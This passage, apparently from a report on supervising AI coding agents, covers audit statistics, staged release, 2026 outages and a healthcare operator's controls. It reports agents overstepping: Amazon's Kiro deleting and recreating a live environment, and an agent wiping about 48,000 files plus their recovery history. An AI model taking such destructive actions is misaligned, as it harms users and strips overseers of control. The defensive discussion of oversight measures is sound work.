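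Audits are much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. If the company audits 400 changes and finds needlessly copied code in 80, it can estimate the rate at 20 percent, give or take 4 points. The estimate is about as precise for 400,000 changes as for 4,000. But if only one change contains a fatal fault, 400 audits have a 10 percent chance of including it if there are 4,000 changes, and a 0.1 percent chance if there are 400,000. Even if that change is audited, auditors who catch 70 percent of faults might still miss the fault.

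Audits are more likely to catch a mistake that an agent repeats. Suppose the agent misunderstands refunds in the same way in 12 of 1,200 changes. Fifty audits have about a 30 percent chance of catching at least one of the 12, and the company can then search for the others. If the mistake occurs in only one change, the chance is about 3 percent. An auditor who finds a mistake should therefore ask where else the agent could have made it, and why the sorting rule let the change through.

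Audits can't show that serious faults are as rare as a company may need. If the booking company merges 1,000 unread changes a quarter and can tolerate one serious fault among them, its serious fault rate must be no more than 0.1 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take nearly 4,300 clean audits, more than four times the number of changes it merges in a quarter. So the company also has to limit the damage from the faults that get through.

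### Staged release

In a staged release, a fault at first reaches only a few users. The booking company could turn on the instalment feature at 20 of its 400 clinics and track failed charges, error messages and support calls. If these increased, it would roll back to the previous version.

Somebody has to decide in advance how much worse the results must get before the company rolls back the new code. Suppose the 20 clinics process 200 card charges a day, and 2 percent normally fail because of expired cards and similar problems. The company decides to roll back if 10 or more charges fail in a day. If the new code works properly, the chance of a rollback on any given day is less than 1 percent. If the code raises the failure rate to 6 percent, the chance is 77 percent on the first day and about 95 percent within two days. A lower limit would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

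Companies move through the stages at very different speeds. According to paddo, Vercel, which hosts websites, releases to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon starts with a single machine and takes most of a week to complete the release. The payments company Stripe released new versions of its payment services 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them (18 percent). Stripe did not say how many rollbacks were false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how many faults they stopped.

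A team can also put a new feature behind a switch and turn it off without installing anything. But somebody has to build the switch before the release, and the switch may not help if the data has changed. If the old code needs a database column that the new version deleted, turning the new feature off will leave both versions broken. paddo advises adding the new column first and keeping both columns until the team is sure it won't need to go back.

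Staged release works best for faults that quickly change something the company measures. If the instalment code charges patients twice in a calendar month, both charges may succeed, so the rate of failed charges stays the same. The company would have to count the patients who were charged twice. Even then, the fault could appear only after the release is complete. If the release begins on 1 January and reaches every clinic by 8 January, a patient whose plan started on 1 January won't pay a second time until 31 January.

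Data corruption can do lasting harm before it shows up in any metric. If new code overwrites the tax rates on old invoices, restoring the old code won't restore the rates. Someone also has to find out which invoices changed and what their original rates were, which is only possible if the company kept a log or a good backup. A security hole may have no visible effect until an attacker finds it, and an attacker who reads patient records may look like an ordinary user. Changes that could cause either problem need review before release, however slowly the company rolls them out.

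Problems with Anthropic's Claude Code were also slow to show. paddo reports that in April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its quality to three changes, including an instruction to be less wordy that made the agent's code worse. At least one of the changes had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for changes that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for some time before it reaches more people. A six-hour stage would not have helped much if users took three weeks to notice the problem.

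Microsoft's outage in November 2026 shows that a fault can survive a long staged release. In July, Microsoft engineers had updated the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, the company's online office software. They saw no problems while releasing the update over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. But under enough load, the update made processes on a server compete for the same resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had mostly tested heavy loads on machines with fewer processor cores, where the fault was less severe.

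Early on 12 November (UTC), traffic from Microsoft Teams moved to these gateways. The outage began about 15 hours later, when North American use was at its peak and nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was offline. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes this combination as within normal operating limits. As servers stopped responding, traffic moved automatically to the healthy ones, which then failed too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that more than 80 percent of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point, and that the disruption lasted nearly 24 hours.

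Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. A company that relies on rollback should therefore test whether it can still remove an old change after making many newer ones. It should also run its load tests on the machines its customers use. According to El Cronista, Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, so the case is not evidence of how often coding agents cause outages.

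### Outages in 2026 and the rules that followed

The best-documented cases that reporters have tied to AI tools come from Amazon, which disputes most of the reporting. In February 2026, the Financial Times described an incident from the previous December at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to Reuters' summary, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours.

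Amazon blamed a user error that left someone's access permissions too broad. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with a manual change. It then required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This rule makes sense on either account, because a second person can question a dangerous permission whether a person or an agent will use it.

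In March, the Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of outages on Amazon's shopping site. As *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) explains, the newspaper cited internal documents about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", partly related to AI-assisted changes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve such changes. Amazon denied introducing this rule. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

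NDTV, relaying a report by Business Insider, describes a broader response in which Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of its most important retail systems. During the reset, engineers had to document changes and get two reviews before releasing them. Amazon has denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, but the reset may have applied to all engineers, so the denial doesn't necessarily contradict the report. Applying the rule to everyone would also be sensible, because if Amazon's account of the wiki is right, a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident in which AI played a part.

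Some firms restrict AI-written code specifically. One firm in Chen and Stratton's study began requiring senior approval for all of it after outages. That rule adds work for senior staff, who already have the longest review queues, so they may approve changes without reading them. Limits on access take less of their time once set up.

Surveys suggest that incidents linked to AI coding tools are widespread. In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools, 81 percent said their organization had had such an incident or outage in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* gives a similar figure, 82 percent, from a survey of 200 technology leaders for New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In the same survey, 94 percent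 rated AI-generated code as better than human code at review, but 78 percent reported more incidents after release.

Both vendors benefit if companies worry about faults in production, and neither survey traced incidents to particular changes. Large companies make so many changes that even a low failure rate could produce a figure like 81 percent. If a company makes 5,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 81 percent. The number of incidents per thousand changes, with the severity of each incident, would be more informative.

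It is also easy to blame AI for outages it did not cause. In the week of Microsoft's outage, the US aviation authority stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI, and that in both cases existing safeguards did not detect or contain the effects of a routine change.

The Kiro incident also shows why reading an agent's code isn't enough. An agent can delete files or change settings while it works without leaving any trace in the code it submits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Only 20 percent of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

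Warnings about past incidents may not change this. Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't know of one. The sample isn't representative. Developers who use agents heavily may also hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company is probably better off removing an agent's ability to delete live data than asking developers to watch for it.

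The agent should also be unable to alter whatever is needed to undo its actions. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that was supposed to clean up a test folder. Some of the folders inside were links to the developer's working files, and the agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 files. It also destroyed the stored history that the developer would have used to recover them. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but keeping a copy that the agent has no permission to change is a simple precaution.

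### A healthcare platform run without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator had to rely on limits of this kind because she couldn't judge the code at all. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records, including incident reports and decision logs. She developed her system of controls as failures exposed weaknesses, rather than designing it in advance.

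She would describe a feature to the main coding agent, then approve or revise its plan before it wrote any code. The finished change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. She then tried the feature in staging, her private copy of the platform. Nothing entered production without her explicit approval, and file permissions blocked the agents from accessing production data.

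She also controlled what the agents carried from one session to the next. At the start of each session, the main agent read a rulebook, a list of unfinished tasks and instructions for recurring jobs. Agents could propose new lessons at the end of a session, but she kept only those she approved for later sessions. Without that control, an agent could have turned one mistaken conclusion into a rule for all its later work.

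Periodically, she had new agents inspect larger parts of the platform for problems that reviews of individual changes had missed. When they confirmed a fault, the main agent had to fix it, look for similar ones elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. She checked these tests by having the failure recreated on purpose. Mutation testing automates the same idea.

These controls worked best for features she could see. She could tell whether a scheduling page suited her practice, but for backups and audits she depended on reports from other software. Several of those reports were misleading, as with the backup monitors, the audit that stopped silently and the pass rate that ignored missing results.

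In the most serious incident, a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted automatic repairs, which disrupted the practice's operations. Ferris and Bonilla don't describe the job, but a payroll run that takes three hours, for example, would never finish if a monitor restarted it after two hours each time.

### Four questions to ask of any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these failures. A manager can raise each one as a question without reading any code.

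| Question | What went wrong on the healthcare platform | What the booking company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check observe the outcome that matters? | Monitors looked at steps of the backup, not at whether it was usable | Compare what each patient actually paid with what the plan required |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped without reporting a failure | Alert the manager if the comparison hasn't finished by 6 a.m. |
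| Do missing and empty results stay visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result | List every clinic, including those that sent no data |
| What can the check do if it is wrong? | A monitor repeatedly tried to repair work that was running normally | Let the check pause new charges, but have a person approve refunds |

The company can test the answers by deliberately causing small failures in its private copy. It could add a wrong charge, stop the nightly comparison and remove one clinic's data, checking each time whether the manager gets the right alert. For the last question, it could give the check a false report of double charges and see how the check responds. The company could easily reverse a pause in charging, but would find it hard to recover a few thousand mistaken refunds.

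The last question also applies to the automatic responses in a staged release. Returning to a version that worked yesterday is usually safe, so a company can let software do it even if some of the alarms are false. Letting software keep repeating an action without knowing whether it helps is riskier. Moving traffic away from a failed server normally helps Microsoft's gateways, but in November it spread the failure to other servers. Limiting the number of attempts before a person has to decide would reduce the damage from such mistakes.

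Asking these questions takes less technical skill than reviewing code, but the person asking still has to know which outcome matters and what could go wrong with it. The operator knew her practice well and spent months learning from incidents. A manager who adopted her rules without her experience might not think to test whether a backup can be restored.

The study covers one operator, one platform and a set of controls that kept changing. The operator had helped create the software and the rules for supervising it, which may have made her account too favourable, so Ferris and Bonilla compared it with the project records where they could. They had no similar practice without these controls to compare with hers, so the study can't show that the controls reduced the number of faults. The coding and reviewing agents came from the same family of models and may have missed some of the same faults.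 This one case shows that a monitor can report success when nobody knows whether the backup works. Researchers would have to test the backups of many such businesses to find out how often this happens.
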